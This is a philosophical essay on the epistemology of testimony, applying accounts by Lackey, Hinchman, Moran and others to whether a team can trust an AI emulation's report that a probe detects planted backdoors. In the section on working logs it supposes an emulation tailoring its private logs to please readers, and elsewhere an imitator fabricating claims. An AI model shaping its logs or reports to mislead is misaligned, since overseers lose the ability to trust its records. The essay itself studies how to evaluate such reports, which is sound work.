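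Coady tries to establish a closer link between testimony and truth. He imagines Martians who make noises that sound like reports but who, whenever we can check, seem to be saying something false. He asks what reason we would have to think they were reporting anything. If we can understand a community's reports only where they are mostly true, then testimony could not have failed to match reality every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), an earlier entry than Leonard's, replies that understanding people requires them to be right mainly about dull matters, such as that there is an earth. People rarely assert these. They assert what they expect to be news to the hearer, and they are more likely to be wrong about that.

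Tyler Burge's 1993 non-reductive view appeals to reason. He says that hearers have an entitlement to believe what they are told, roughly a right to believe it even if they can't give a justification. Paul Faulkner's opening essay in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012) describes non-reductive theories as basing a general entitlement on the rationality of speakers and on what understanding them involves. Burge thinks that a rational speaker needs a motive to lie, and that "lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness." Faulkner objects that speakers often do have such motives. A speaker wants to influence her audience, while her audience wants accurate information, so a hearer needs a particular reason to think these aims coincide.

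All three arguments were made about human speakers, and they apply unevenly to emulations. A faithful brain emulation would share the original's natural inclination to truth, and would be rational if she is. An answer imitator has learned to write as truthful people write, so much of what it says will be true, but this gives little reason to trust what it says about a new measurement. Burge's point about motives gives even less, because an answer imitator can make something up without a motive.

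Jennifer Lackey, whose 2008 account of testimony many later writers discuss, offers a closer parallel. She imagines someone who sees creatures from another planet drop a notebook. It appears to be in English and to say that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to think this false, but he also doesn't know whether the aliens care about accuracy, or whether the notebook is a diary or a novel. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe it, so a lack of reasons for doubt cannot be enough to justify belief.

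A non-reductionist can answer that the default was meant only for normal conditions, and that an alien author is not normal. This defends the principle but does not help the team, whose author is an emulation. The team knows much more about the emulation than the finder knows about the aliens, including whom its builders copied and how. But that knowledge is evidence, and a team that relies on it is doing what the reductionist recommends.

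Fricker points out that a hearer's default right to believe can be stronger or weaker, depending on what cancels it. In a strong version, only evidence that the claim is false or the speaker untrustworthy cancels it. In a weak version, anything that raises a question about the speaker's trustworthiness is enough. The strong version is too generous, since it would let the team believe the 95% figure simply because the team cannot check it. Under the weak version, the team loses its default as soon as it learns that an emulation wrote the report, and has to look for evidence, because it does not yet know what the copying preserved.

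The team already knows a good deal about new human colleagues in general, which is a reply to people who feel it is unfair to believe a new hire, but not the emulation, without any such inquiry. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the background evidence hearers have about strangers: most testimony is true, people teach their children to be honest, liars risk their reputations, and lying seldom pays. It adds that hearers can dismiss wildly implausible claims. Only this last protection works the same way for every speaker, and it doesn't help the team assess a plausible figure like 95%.

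### Putting numbers on a speaker's word

Hume's advice about a witness who reports a miracle is to compare two probabilities: that the witness deceives or is mistaken, and that the event really happened. Alvin Goldman and others have used Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, to explain how hearers can get reasons to accept testimony. Let p be a claim and E the fact that the emulation asserts it. The rule is:

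Pr(p | E) = Pr(E | p) × Pr(p) ÷ [Pr(E | p) × Pr(p) + Pr(E | not-p) × Pr(not-p)]

Pr(p) is the prior, the team's confidence in the claim before reading the report. Pr(E | p) is how likely the emulation is to assert the claim if the claim is true, and Pr(E | not-p) is how likely it is to do so if the claim is false. Pr(p | E) is the posterior, the confidence the team should have after reading the report.

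Suppose the team starts with a 0.2 probability that the probe catches at least 95% of planted backdoors, and the emulation asserts claims like this 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. If the emulation asserts this claim, the posterior is (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69. If the emulation asserted only 2% of false claims, the posterior would be 0.18 ÷ 0.196, or about 0.92.

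If 200 of 1,000 such claims are true, the emulation asserts 180 of the true ones. At the 10% rate, it also asserts 80 of the 800 false ones, so 180 of its 260 assertions are true. At the 2% rate, it asserts 16 false ones, so 180 of its 196 assertions are true.

Avoiding false assertions matters much more here than asserting more true claims. If the emulation asserted every true claim but still asserted 10% of false ones, the posterior would rise only from 0.69 to 0.71. To raise the team's posterior to 0.95, the emulation would have to assert only about 1.2% of false claims. An emulation that often says "I don't know" could therefore be much more useful than one that always answers.

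The prior matters too. With the original 90% and 10% rates, a claim that began at 0.02 would rise only to about 0.16, while one that began at 0.5 would rise to 0.9. Reliability therefore depends on the questions as well as the speaker. If half the claims in one set are true and only a fifth are true in another, the same emulation will be right in 90% of its assertions about the first set and 69% about the second. A good record on easy questions can therefore overstate how reliable the emulation will be on research.

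A reader needs to assess a sign-off separately from the claims in the report, by comparing how often the emulation signs off on analyses it has checked with how often it signs off on those it hasn't. If it adds "I have checked this analysis" to every report, the sentence is no evidence that it checked any particular one.

Fricker wants an account of testimony to separate the evidence a hearer already has about p from what the speaker's word adds, so that the hearer can weigh the two when they conflict. Bayes' rule does this by putting the earlier evidence in the prior and the team's view of the speaker in the two assertion rates (how likely the speaker is to assert p if it is true, and if it is false).

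The rule does not specify where the team should get those rates. A reductionist says the team needs evidence for them. A reliabilist cares more about what the rates actually are. Suppose the team has been told that the emulation asserts 2% of false claims, but the real figure is 10%. The team will be 92% confident in claims of which only 69% are true, and calculating more carefully will not reveal the mistake.

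### Learning from words

Many philosophers think testimony passes knowledge from one mind to another. On this view, a hearer can know p from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows p. If this is right and an emulation believes nothing, the team cannot know anything from its testimony, even if it is always right.

Lackey argues that the view is wrong because we learn from speakers' words, not their beliefs. On her account, a speaker's statements must be reliable, and the speaker's beliefs matter only so far as they affect those statements. The hearer also needs some positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, though these need not be enough to justify his belief on their own, and he must have no undefeated reason for doubt. The account thus combines a reductionist demand on the hearer with a reliabilist demand on the statement.

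Her first case is a creationist teacher, Stella, who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. The children now seem to know this, though Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

In the case of the consistent liar, a woman systematically mistakes one kind of animal for another and systematically lies about what she thinks she has seen. When she sees a deer, for example, she takes it for a horse and, meaning to deceive, says that it was a deer. The two faults cancel out, so her statements about animals are nearly always true even though her beliefs about them are nearly always false. Lackey holds that people can learn from her which animals are nearby.

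The two cases apply to different claims an emulation might make. When it repeats a figure that the original expert measured years ago, it is in Stella's position, because someone earlier in the chain of testimony knows the figure. The 95% figure is more like the liar's deer, because nobody else has seen it. If the liar's hearers can know about the deer, then the team could in principle know about the probe from a system that believes nothing, provided its design makes its statements about probes reliably true.

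One reply to the creationist teacher case is that someone earlier in the chain of testimony had the knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explain, some philosophers now require only that the *first* speaker knows p by some means other than testimony, and the biologists behind Stella's textbooks presumably do. Lackey and others respond with cases where the first speaker doesn't know either. In one of Lackey's cases, an optometrist wrongly tells Persia that eye drops have made her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger and tells her friend Fred. Her eyes were working perfectly, but she had no right to trust them after what she had heard, so she doesn't know there was a badger. Fred, who knows nothing about the drops, seems to learn from her that there was.

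Another complaint is that Stella misrepresents herself, since one should assert only what one knows. This is a criticism of her conduct and doesn't show that the children failed to learn from her, because a speaker can break the rules of assertion and still give a hearer knowledge.

The case of the consistent liar is harder to accept. Fricker describes testimony as a link that runs through how the speaker herself acquired the belief she passes on. She excludes cases where someone treats a group of creatures as a barometer, learning which of their noises go with which states of the world without regarding them as agents. On this definition, a hearer who knew about the liar's two faults and relied on them would be using her as a barometer. A hearer who didn't know about them would think he was trusting an honest witness and would be wrong about why her statements were true.

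The same dispute has arisen over language models. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) discusses an argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller about airport loudspeakers. They ask why an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement and travellers learn the same thing from it. Almotahari answers that asserting is a cooperative act that requires a kind of respect for the hearer's aims, of which present models are incapable. But he allows that people may get knowledge from models in another way, perhaps as they do from reliable clocks.

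If the team only wants to know whether the probe works, it can rely on the emulation as it would on a clock, because the calculation with Bayes' rule is the same whether the emulation is a witness or an instrument. The liar should still worry the team. Her statements are true only because her lies happen to correct her mistakes, and that might stop if an animal confused her in a new way. Honest witnesses have a more general safeguard, because they try to say what they have found and can notice when something is odd. A system with no beliefs might be just as reliable as a witness on the kinds of probe its builders tested, but give no sign when it meets a different kind.

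The worry remains even when the speaker knows that what they say is true. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts Fred Dretske's example of a wine expert who can recognise both Médoc and Chianti, and who knows that Médoc comes from Bordeaux but wrongly thinks that Chianti does too. He tells a novice, truly, that the Médoc they are drinking is a Bordeaux. Dretske says that the expert knows this but the novice does not, because the expert would have said the same about a Chianti. Some philosophers doubt that the expert's own knowledge survives such a confusion. Still, the example suggests that the team should ask whether any emulation, including a faithful copy of a brain, would also have reported 95% for a probe that catches only 70%.

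## The assurance view of testimony

Reductionists and reliabilists think it makes no difference whether a speaker wanted anyone to rely on her statements. Assurance theorists think this leaves out the responsibility she takes on when she gives someone her word.

*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) starts from a 1946 remark by J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied what people do with words. Austin says that if someone makes you a promise, you may rely on it and even make your own promises based on it. In the same way, if someone says to you "I know", you are entitled to say that you know too, at second hand. A person who says "I know" lightly may be responsible for getting you into trouble.

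Hinchman admits that the remark looks wrong on reflection. A hearer often does not know the speaker's grounds, so it is hard to see how her right to believe p could become his. He might accept her word because he has found her reliable, but then he is relying on his own judgement of her. If she is wrong, she has caused his mistake without being answerable for it.

Angus Ross argued in 1986 that a speaker is answerable for what she says. Her words, unlike smoke from a fire, are something she chooses, and her hearer knows this. Ross argued that she cannot see her own choice of words as evidence that they are true, so she cannot honestly offer them to anyone else as evidence. A researcher deciding whether to write 95% or 70% can't settle the matter by waiting to see which number she writes. She can, however, guarantee the number, and her team can accept the guarantee.

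Ross is right about the researcher's own position, but that doesn't rule out her team treating what she writes as evidence. Similarly, a neighbour who sees a man wearing a coat learns something about the weather, even though the man learns nothing about it from his own decision to wear one.

### Believing the speaker

Richard Moran developed Ross's argument in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), which gave the assurance view its name. He distinguishes believing a speaker from believing her statement. In a review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* (2018) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Graham imagines saying in a strong Scottish accent that he is Scottish. A listener who believes this because of the accent believes the statement, but treats Graham's speech as a sign and would have learned the same thing if Graham had been talking about the weather.

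The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same contrast with an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you with no plan to leave, I deceive you by giving you misleading evidence. If I tell you "I am leaving town", I invite you to understand and believe me, and I become responsible for the truth of what I say.

Moran thinks a speaker can give this kind of reason only because she speaks freely. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, discusses Moran's contrast between blurting something out and speaking because someone has electrically stimulated one's brain. Moran thinks that someone who blurts out a remark she meant to keep to herself has still told her hearer something. If electrodes made the researcher say "95%", her team might learn something, perhaps that the number was on her mind. But she would not have taken responsibility for it, because people can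 only take on a responsibility knowingly.

If a hearer treats speech only as a sign of what the speaker believes, the speaker's freedom is a drawback, because it allows her to lie. Moran argues that, on this view, it would be ideal to read people's minds instead of listening to them. Graham replies that asking is often the only way to find out what somebody believes. That explains why people depend on speech, but it doesn't show whether a mind-reader would miss anything by doing without it.

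A case in Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* suggests that he would. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. His brain-wave detector correctly shows that his friend Serena believes they are. But Henrik may have had food poisoning recently and want better grounds than Serena needs for herself. If she tells him the leftovers are fine, she can take his standards into account, whereas her private belief doesn't reflect them. Similarly, a quick test might convince the researcher that her probe works well enough to plan her week around it, but she might still not tell her team to screen a model with it.

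This is the best case for thinking that telling adds something to belief, but what it adds could still be evidence. If the researcher tells people only what meets their standards, her telling them shows that the claim has passed a stricter test.

Schmitt (2010), in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads Moran's account as having two tiers. The speaker's assurance, or the hearer's acceptance of it, makes her utterance a reason to believe p. Background conditions then determine whether it is a *good* reason. The speaker must be sincere and have met her epistemic responsibilities. For a research claim, meeting them roughly means having done the work the claim requires.

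Moran uses an example to show why assurance has to come first. If you hear someone say "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", you don't yet know whether to ask how reliable they are about Spanish weather, because they may only be practising their vowels. As Graham explains, Moran also distinguishes sincerity as believing what one says from sincerity as having the justification one claims to have. The hearer's reason depends on the justification, so a lawyer with an excellent argument for a claim she doesn't believe still has the justification her hearer needs.

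### Telling as an invitation

Telling means addressing a claim to someone as something to be taken on one's word, as opposed to merely asserting it in their presence. Hinchman describes it as an invitation to trust, and defines it roughly as follows:

A speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that, in asserting p, she intends him to gain access to a prima facie entitlement to believe p, and to gain it by recognising this intention.

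An entitlement is prima facie if something else could defeat it. The hearer gains *access* to the entitlement by understanding what the speaker is doing, but he acquires it only if he trusts her. He can trust her without believing p. Suppose she looks at what looks like a window and tells him it is sunny, but he knows that it is a very realistic painting. He can trust her about the weather, but what he knows about the painting defeats his entitlement.

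Hinchman introduces the idea with an example in which a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. He understands her but slights her by not thinking she has given him any reason to believe it. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could ignore what she said without slighting her. He also would not slight her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he would then be doubting the watch rather than her.

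People sometimes deliberately assert something without telling it to anyone. Suppose Stephen thinks Anna has been cruel to her mother, but knows that saying so will start a row. So he wonders aloud, as if to himself, whether some of the remarks at her parents' house were a bit cruel. If this works, Anna gets evidence of what he thinks, but she can't demand that he justify it, because he does not seem to have been talking to her.

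Hinchman compares trusting a speaker to trusting one's memory. A man who remembers eating cereal this morning can reasonably believe he ate it without first collecting evidence that his memory is good, though his memory does have to be good on such matters. Likewise, a hearer needs no positive evidence that a speaker is trustworthy. But his trust gives him no warrant if she is untrustworthy on the subject, or if he ought to be aware of good evidence that she is.

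This leaves open what makes a speaker untrustworthy. She might be untrustworthy only if there is evidence against her, but Hinchman leans towards the stronger requirement that she in fact be reliable on the subject. If she is, she can entitle her hearer to believe p even when she has no justification for believing it herself. He thinks her reliability depends on her present character, not her past record, and that a hearer may see, by looking a liar in the eye, that she has reformed. Psychological evidence that people are poor at spotting false statements makes this last claim doubtful even for a human speaker.

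Hinchman's account avoids two problems he sees in its rivals. Reductionists let a hearer take someone's word only when he already has enough evidence to do without it, and non-reductionists give him some right to believe even an utterly untrustworthy speaker. But on Hinchman's account, a hearer may have no way of telling in advance whether his trust gives him warrant. This matters a good deal when he is deciding how to screen an AI model, though it matters little when a stranger tells him the time.

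Hinchman adds that on some subjects the act of telling is itself evidence against the speaker. A colleague who simply tells you what consciousness is shows that she has no idea how hard the question is. An emulation that reports 95% without mentioning how many networks it tested may provide similar evidence against itself.

### Passing the buck

When someone challenges a belief that a hearer formed on a speaker's word, the hearer may refer the challenger to the speaker. Philosophers call this passing the buck. If an auditor asks the team's leader why she thinks the probe works, she can say that the researcher told her and refer the auditor to the researcher. The researcher must then give reasons for what she said, or she has misled the team. How much she has to say depends on the claim. As Hinchman notes, "I just looked" is usually enough to justify telling someone that it's raining.

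Benjamin McMyler, whose 2011 book defends a version of the assurance view, thinks evidential views can't explain why a hearer can pass a challenge to his belief on to the speaker. In Nickel's summary, McMyler argues that if testimony were evidence, the hearer would be responsible for gathering and weighing it, so it would make sense for him to defend his belief himself. He can pass the challenge on only because the speaker has accepted responsibility for answering it.

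The argument is inconclusive, because people also refer questions to others when they are plainly relying on evidence. A chemist may treat a supplier's certificate as evidence that a reference sample is pure, and still send anyone who questions its purity to the supplier. We would already expect this on Hardwig's account, since the expert is the one who has the reasons.

In the draft paper *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) doubt that passing the buck relieves the hearer of any responsibility. Betsy tells Irene that a certain road is a short cut. Irene tells Dean, who takes it and gets them lost. When Dean complains, "But Betsy told me" is a feeble excuse for Irene to give, and "But Betsy told me, and she has always given me good directions" is much better. If Betsy had taken over part of the responsibility for Irene's belief, the first excuse should have been worth something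 by itself.

An assurance theorist can reply that Betsy is responsible for the claim about the road, while Irene is responsible for having trusted Betsy. Hinchman says that a trusting hearer remains answerable for whether his trust is reasonable. This is a good reply to the example, but it means that even though the team's leader can pass the auditor's questions about the probe to the person or system that reported on it, she must still explain why she believed that source.

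### Is a speaker's word tainted evidence?

The main argument for the assurance view combines Ross's point about choice with Moran's about responsibility:

1. A speaker who tells a hearer that p chooses her words freely in order to give him a reason to believe p, and he knows this.
2. Anything that someone has deliberately produced to get others to believe p is tainted as evidence for p.
3. So, considered only as evidence, her words give him no good reason to believe p.
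4. But speakers often do give hearers good reasons to believe things by telling them.
5. In telling him that p, she takes responsibility for its truth.
6. So his reason comes from her taking responsibility, and it is not evidence.

The claim about free choice needs only a small correction, because people sometimes tell others things without having planned to. In Lawlor's example, Sabine is playing tennis with a friend and blurts out, "you are so competitive!" A written research report is much more deliberate, so the claim fits it well enough.

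The claim about tainted evidence is the weak point. Moran supports it with the example of an investigator who takes a footprint and a cigarette butt to be clues, but stops trusting them when he learns that somebody put them there to make him draw a certain conclusion. Graham points out that this evidence seems tainted because we imagine someone trying to frame an innocent man. If we imagine instead that someone left it for our benefit, it seems perfectly good. He adds that a theist may think God made the laws of nature evident so that people could read his thoughts, and need not think God a fraud.

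Moran could reply that the value of a deliberate sign as evidence depends on the speaker's aims, so the hearer has to form a view of her before he can use it. That is true, but Hume would have agreed, since he tells us to hesitate when witnesses have an interest in what they say. Once the hearer has reason to think that the speaker wants to inform him, her deliberateness helps, because she will have chosen words he can understand and left out what would mislead him.

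Without the claim about tainted evidence, the argument no longer shows that words are useless as evidence. Only a sceptic would deny that people often get good reasons from what others tell them. But speakers don't always take responsibility. A student answering an exam question does not ask the examiner to rely on her answer. Graham mentions small children, who can tell their parents where their toys are but rarely, if ever, assure them of it in Moran's sense.

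The conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. A speaker who knows that others can hold her to account has a motive to be careful, and hearers can work this out. Nickel describes this as one way buck-passing makes speakers more reliable. Taking responsibility could therefore be what makes her word good evidence. Assurance theorists need a further argument to show that taking responsibility provides some other kind of reason, and they often look for one in the comparison with promising.

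### Promises and invitations

Schmitt finds three differences between promising and assuring. First, a promise takes effect only if the other person accepts it. If someone promises Elmer and Alma that he will weed the garden, and only Elmer accepts, then only Elmer may count on it. But someone who assures you that it rained in Portland has vouched for it whether or not you accept. Second, an irresponsible promise is still binding, whereas an irresponsible assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe what was said. Third, a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, while a firmer assurance generally gives a better reason to believe.

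Hinchman could accept all this. His comparison requires only that in both acts the speaker means to entitle someone to something by having that person recognize what the speaker is doing. But the difference over irresponsibility matters, because it is up to the researcher whether she keeps a promise to repeat her test, whereas she can't make the probe catch 95% of backdoors by giving her word that it does.

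Schmitt's main objection is that an assurance gives the hearer at most a practical reason, which is a reason to do something. Accepting a dinner invitation gives you a reason to go, but that reason is outweighed if going would be dangerous. Similarly, suppose you accept someone's invitation to trust her about p, and then a third person credibly threatens to hurt you if you do. The threat can outweigh the reason that accepting her invitation gave you. But it can't weaken a reason to think that p is true, because it has no bearing on whether p is true. So accepting the invitation didn't give you a reason of that kind.

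The speaker's offer to take responsibility may give the hearer a reason to believe her, but Schmitt replies that the hearer accepts the offer only after she has spoken, too late to affect whether she made the claim responsibly. She can offer only to take the consequences if she didn't, and she could make the same offer after deciding what to say by tossing a coin. If the emulation's builders offered to pay for any damage caused by a faulty probe, the team would have useful insurance, but the probe would be no more likely to work. The offer would support the 95% figure only if the builders would not have made it without good grounds, in which case it would be evidence.

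The best reply is to give up the idea that accepting an invitation creates the reason. On Hinchman's comparison with memory, the hearer's warrant comes from trusting a reliable speaker while staying alert to signs that she isn't reliable. A threat wouldn't affect this warrant any more than it would affect his warrant for believing what he remembers about breakfast. The invitation matters because it makes this sort of trust possible.

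This reply avoids the threat, but now the speaker's reliability, rather than the guarantee, seems to give the hearer knowledge. Maitra and Nolan, following Jennifer Lackey, argue this with a dilemma. Dean guarantees to Irene that a tree is a scribbly gum. If she has plenty of evidence that he knows nothing about trees, his guarantee can't give her knowledge. If she has evidence that he is an expert, he only needs to say what the tree is, and the guarantee is superfluous.

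In a middle case, Irene has no evidence about Dean either way, and he is in fact an expert. This is the case Hinchman cares about, and he would say that she learns what the tree is by trusting him. But a reliabilist could say the same without mentioning an invitation. The assurance theorist can still cite Nickel's point that someone who speaks *to* you can adjust what she says to your needs. This is a real difference, but you benefit from it only if the speaker is good at judging your needs.

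### The eavesdropper

Lackey's best-known objection is about a listener to whom the speaker gives no assurance. Schmitt quotes her example, in which Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. They think they are alone in the office, but Earl is eavesdropping. What Ben says is true, and he has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl know the same things about how reliable Ben is, and neither has any reason for doubt. Ben has given his word only to Kate, but Earl seems to have just as good a reason to believe him.

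Assurance theorists have replied in two different ways. Ross and Hinchman would insist that Kate, unlike Earl, can resent Ben in a special way if he turns out to be untrustworthy, because he invited her trust. If she refuses to believe him, he can feel slighted by her in a way he couldn't by Earl. Schmitt accepts that these differences are real. But as Lackey says, they don't seem to be *epistemic* differences. Ben is no less likely to be wrong when the listener is Kate rather than Earl.

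Moran gives up the claim that only the addressee gets the reason. Graham explains his position by comparing it to a speed limit. Only the police may enforce the limit, but every driver can expect other drivers to keep roughly to it, because they all know that the police can stop them. Similarly, only Kate can hold Ben to what he said, but Earl knows that she can, so he and Kate can both infer that Ben would not have risked her complaint without good grounds.

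This is the better reply, because it gives Kate and Earl the same reason and explains why it matters that Ben is speaking to someone. But it seems to abandon the claim that the reason is not evidence. A driver who expects others to keep to the speed limit predicts their behaviour from their incentives, and Earl does the same with Ben. Graham himself says an assurance can count as a distinctive kind of evidence if we use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, as many philosophers do.

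Moran also argues that the eavesdropper would have no reason to believe the speaker if the speaker had not been assuring *someone*. Schmitt disagrees. Suppose you overhear a person answering a question and think she is assuring the questioner, but then learn that she was sitting an exam. You might lower your confidence if she is a beginner and the question was hard, but you wouldn't conclude that her answer had given you no reason to believe it. So a statement can support belief even if the speaker was not assuring anyone of it.

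### Staking a reputation

Maitra and Nolan turn Moran's observation about incentives into a rival theory, the Staking View. Speakers know that people remember who has misled them. A speaker who makes a claim therefore risks her reputation as a source, and her willingness to take that risk is some evidence that the claim is true. Similarly, learning that a friend has bet money on rain tomorrow gives you some evidence that it will rain, even if you don't trust him, and a larger bet gives you more.

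The theory explains much that attracted people to the assurance view. Someone who says "take my word for it" raises her stake. A speaker usually has more to lose by misleading a friend than a passer-by, so her word to a friend is better evidence. Newspaper readers are more suspicious of an anonymous source because it risks less. The theory also accounts for the eavesdropper, since Earl can see what Ben stands to lose with Kate. The speaker's freedom matters because someone who speaks at gunpoint, or in his sleep, isn't choosing to risk anything.

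It is harder to explain how hearers learn from strangers. A visitor to Canberra who asks a passer-by for directions will never see him again, so the passer-by has almost nothing at stake, but the visitor still seems to learn the way. Maitra and Nolan reply that people act from habit and don't calculate afresh whether to be reliable each time they speak. They add that hearers can also use other evidence, such as the fact that most people tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. This is plausible, but it means reputation explains only part of what hearers learn from speakers.

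An assurance theorist can also object that if you believe a friend only because she has too much to lose by lying, you don't really trust her. She would be right to feel hurt. But Maitra and Nolan don't deny that trust has a place in friendship. The friend's hurt does not show that her word was a special kind of reason for belief, because it may show only that friends owe each other more than a correct estimate of the evidence.

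A more serious limitation is that a staked reputation is good evidence only if people are likely to discover mistakes. Suppose a speaker gains 1 unit when others believe her and loses 20 if they find out that she was wrong. If they discover half of all errors, she loses an average of 10 units per false claim, so she can expect to gain by speaking only when she thinks she is less than 10% likely to be wrong. If they discover only one error in twenty, she loses an average of 1 unit per false claim, so she can expect to gain by speaking even when she is nearly certain that she is wrong.

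A team that can't check a report is in nearly this position, unless it later finds out that a probe has failed. Hardwig also doubted that self-interest keeps scientists honest. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose university found in 2011 that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Stapel had a great reputation to lose, and his colleagues and doctoral students had believed what he told them. Nickel uses the case against assurance views, which seem to approve of the colleagues' trust, and concludes that science needs substantial independent checks. The case counts at least as strongly against relying on Stapel's reputation instead.

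### A result in the working log

Suppose now that the emulation has not yet sent its report. A team member opens the emulation's working log, the running record of its steps, and finds the line "probe catches 95% of planted backdoors". The emulation has not addressed this line to anyone, so the team member is in one respect worse placed than Earl, who overheard Ben assuring Kate.

Hinchman would say that nobody has told the team anything. He agrees with Fricker that someone who merely overhears a claim needs independent evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. Moran's reply to the eavesdropper doesn't help either, because it depends on someone having the right to complain. Lawlor, who treats telling as something that speaker and hearer do together, would presumably reach the same result, since the log contains no proposal for anyone to accept. On each of these accounts, the line in the log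 doesn't give the team the special kind of reason that telling provides, even if the original researcher wrote it herself.

The log might still be excellent evidence. If the emulation ran the tests and recorded the result as it went, the team can learn anything about the probe from the log that it could have learned from the report. It could learn more, because the log may include failed runs that the report leaves out. And if Moran were right that deliberate attempts to influence a reader taint the evidence, a private log would be better evidence than a report.

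But the log would have to be really private. An emulation may tailor its logs to readers if it has information that people read them, or if its builders rewarded it for logs that readers liked. The team would then be in Anna's position, overhearing remarks that were meant for it, from a speaker that has avoided being answerable for them. Hinchman notes that people often find an overheard remark more convincing than one addressed to them, so a team could easily trust such a log too much.

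Another difficulty with a private log is that the reader may not know what kind of statement each line is. "Probe catches 95% of planted backdoors" could be a measurement, a guess to test later, or a target copied from the project plan. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, argues that a hearer who is unsure whether a statement is an assertion has more work to do before he can get knowledge from it, though he can sometimes do that work. In Goldberg's main example, a speaker has such high standards that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who has kept a record of her speculations can learn from them. Goldberg suggests that a diary may be similar, because its writer can aim to get things right without aiming to communicate with anyone.

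The team could do the same by checking a sample of old log entries to see how often lines phrased like this one were measurements, and how often those measurements were right. A good record for the emulation's finished reports would not be enough. The emulation might have tested the probe on twenty networks, recorded 95%, and used the figure only to decide what to try next. Nineteen successes out of twenty may be enough for that purpose but not for screening a model. If the original researcher were reporting to the team, she would know the difference and run a larger test first.

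If an auditor questions the figure, the team's leader also can't pass responsibility for defending it to the emulation. She can show him the log, but she can't claim that the emulation gave her its word. If she asks it whether the figure is right and it says yes, she then has its word, provided that an emulation can give its word at all. The answer would be most valuable if the emulation checked the figure before replying.

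### When her word is a good reason

Suppose that, this last case aside, the assurance theorist is right, and a report addressed to the team gives them a reason that isn't evidence. On Moran's own account, it is still a good reason only if the background conditions hold. In a passage that Schmitt quotes, Moran allows that these conditions "can themselves be construed as evidential" and that they are not up to the speaker. If the researcher sends her team the 95% figure without having tested the probe, she has given them her word, but it is a bad reason to believe her.

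Two reports could therefore be sincere assurances in the same words, while only one rests on a test of the probe. The team couldn't tell from the assurance alone which one it had received. To find out, the team would have to ask whether the speaker did the work and how often her claims of this sort are true, as a reductionist would have done from the start. A hearer who follows Hinchman need not ask these questions before trusting her, but whether he has warrant still depends on the answers.

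Her assurance is still useful, because it settles who must answer for the claim and may lead her to check her work more carefully before making it. But if she is right about probes only 70% of the time when she gives her word, a team that knows nothing else about the claim should be about 70% confident in it, however sincere she is.

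## Whether an emulation can give its assurance

When the team asks the emulation whether it stands behind the 95% figure, it may well write back that it does. A short argument concludes that this would not be an assurance, whatever words the emulation used:

1. To give an assurance is to take responsibility for the truth of a claim.
2. Only something that others can hold responsible can take responsibility.
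3. Nobody can hold the emulation responsible.
4. So the emulation gives no assurance.

A reliabilist could accept all of this and still trust the emulation as much as before, but an assurance theorist could not, because the team would lack the reason for belief that telling is supposed to provide.

### Taking responsibility

The first premise is close to a definition. Moran would add that the speaker must take on the responsibility freely and knowingly, and Hinchman that she must intend her hearer to recognise what she is offering. Löhr stresses in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the speaker is also responsible to someone in particular. A drunk driver who causes a crash answers to the whole community, but someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays answers to you for whether this is true and whether he has a good reason for saying it. So to assure the team, the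 emulation would have to be capable of owing the team something.

In the second premise, "can hold responsible" could mean that someone is in a position to penalise the speaker, or that blaming her or demanding her reasons would make sense, as it doesn't make sense to blame a thermometer. It must mean the latter, because a researcher who tells her colleagues a result on her deathbed gives them her word, though nobody will ever be able to call her to account. The third premise needs the same reading. It therefore isn't enough to show that nobody can sue an emulation or cut its pay, since nobody will be able to penalise the dying researcher either.

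The philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion supports the second premise. He thinks that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons, accepting what follows from it and rejecting what it rules out. Someone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to accepting that it conducts electricity and rejecting that it is aluminium. Assertions also commit speakers to actions. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that she ought to run, doesn't really mean what she says. Someone who asserts that a probe catches at least 95% of planted backdoors ought to withdraw the figure, or explain what went wrong, if the probe misses six of the next ten.

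Brandom also thinks that people have such commitments only because they hold one another to them. He compares this to being good at chess. You can think you're a good player, but whether you count as one depends on the players whose judgement you accept. If he is right, nobody can take on a commitment that no one could hold them to. His theory doesn't specify who can join the practice, though, and it allows a community that includes emulations.

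### The testimony gap

Philosophers of technology speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and nobody is properly to blame. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the same facts create a gap in testimony. Most writers on the subject agree that machines are not responsible for what they do. Asserting is an act, so machines are not responsible for their assertions either, and on Brandom's account this means that they don't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They think this has gone unnoticed because someone has nearly always vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

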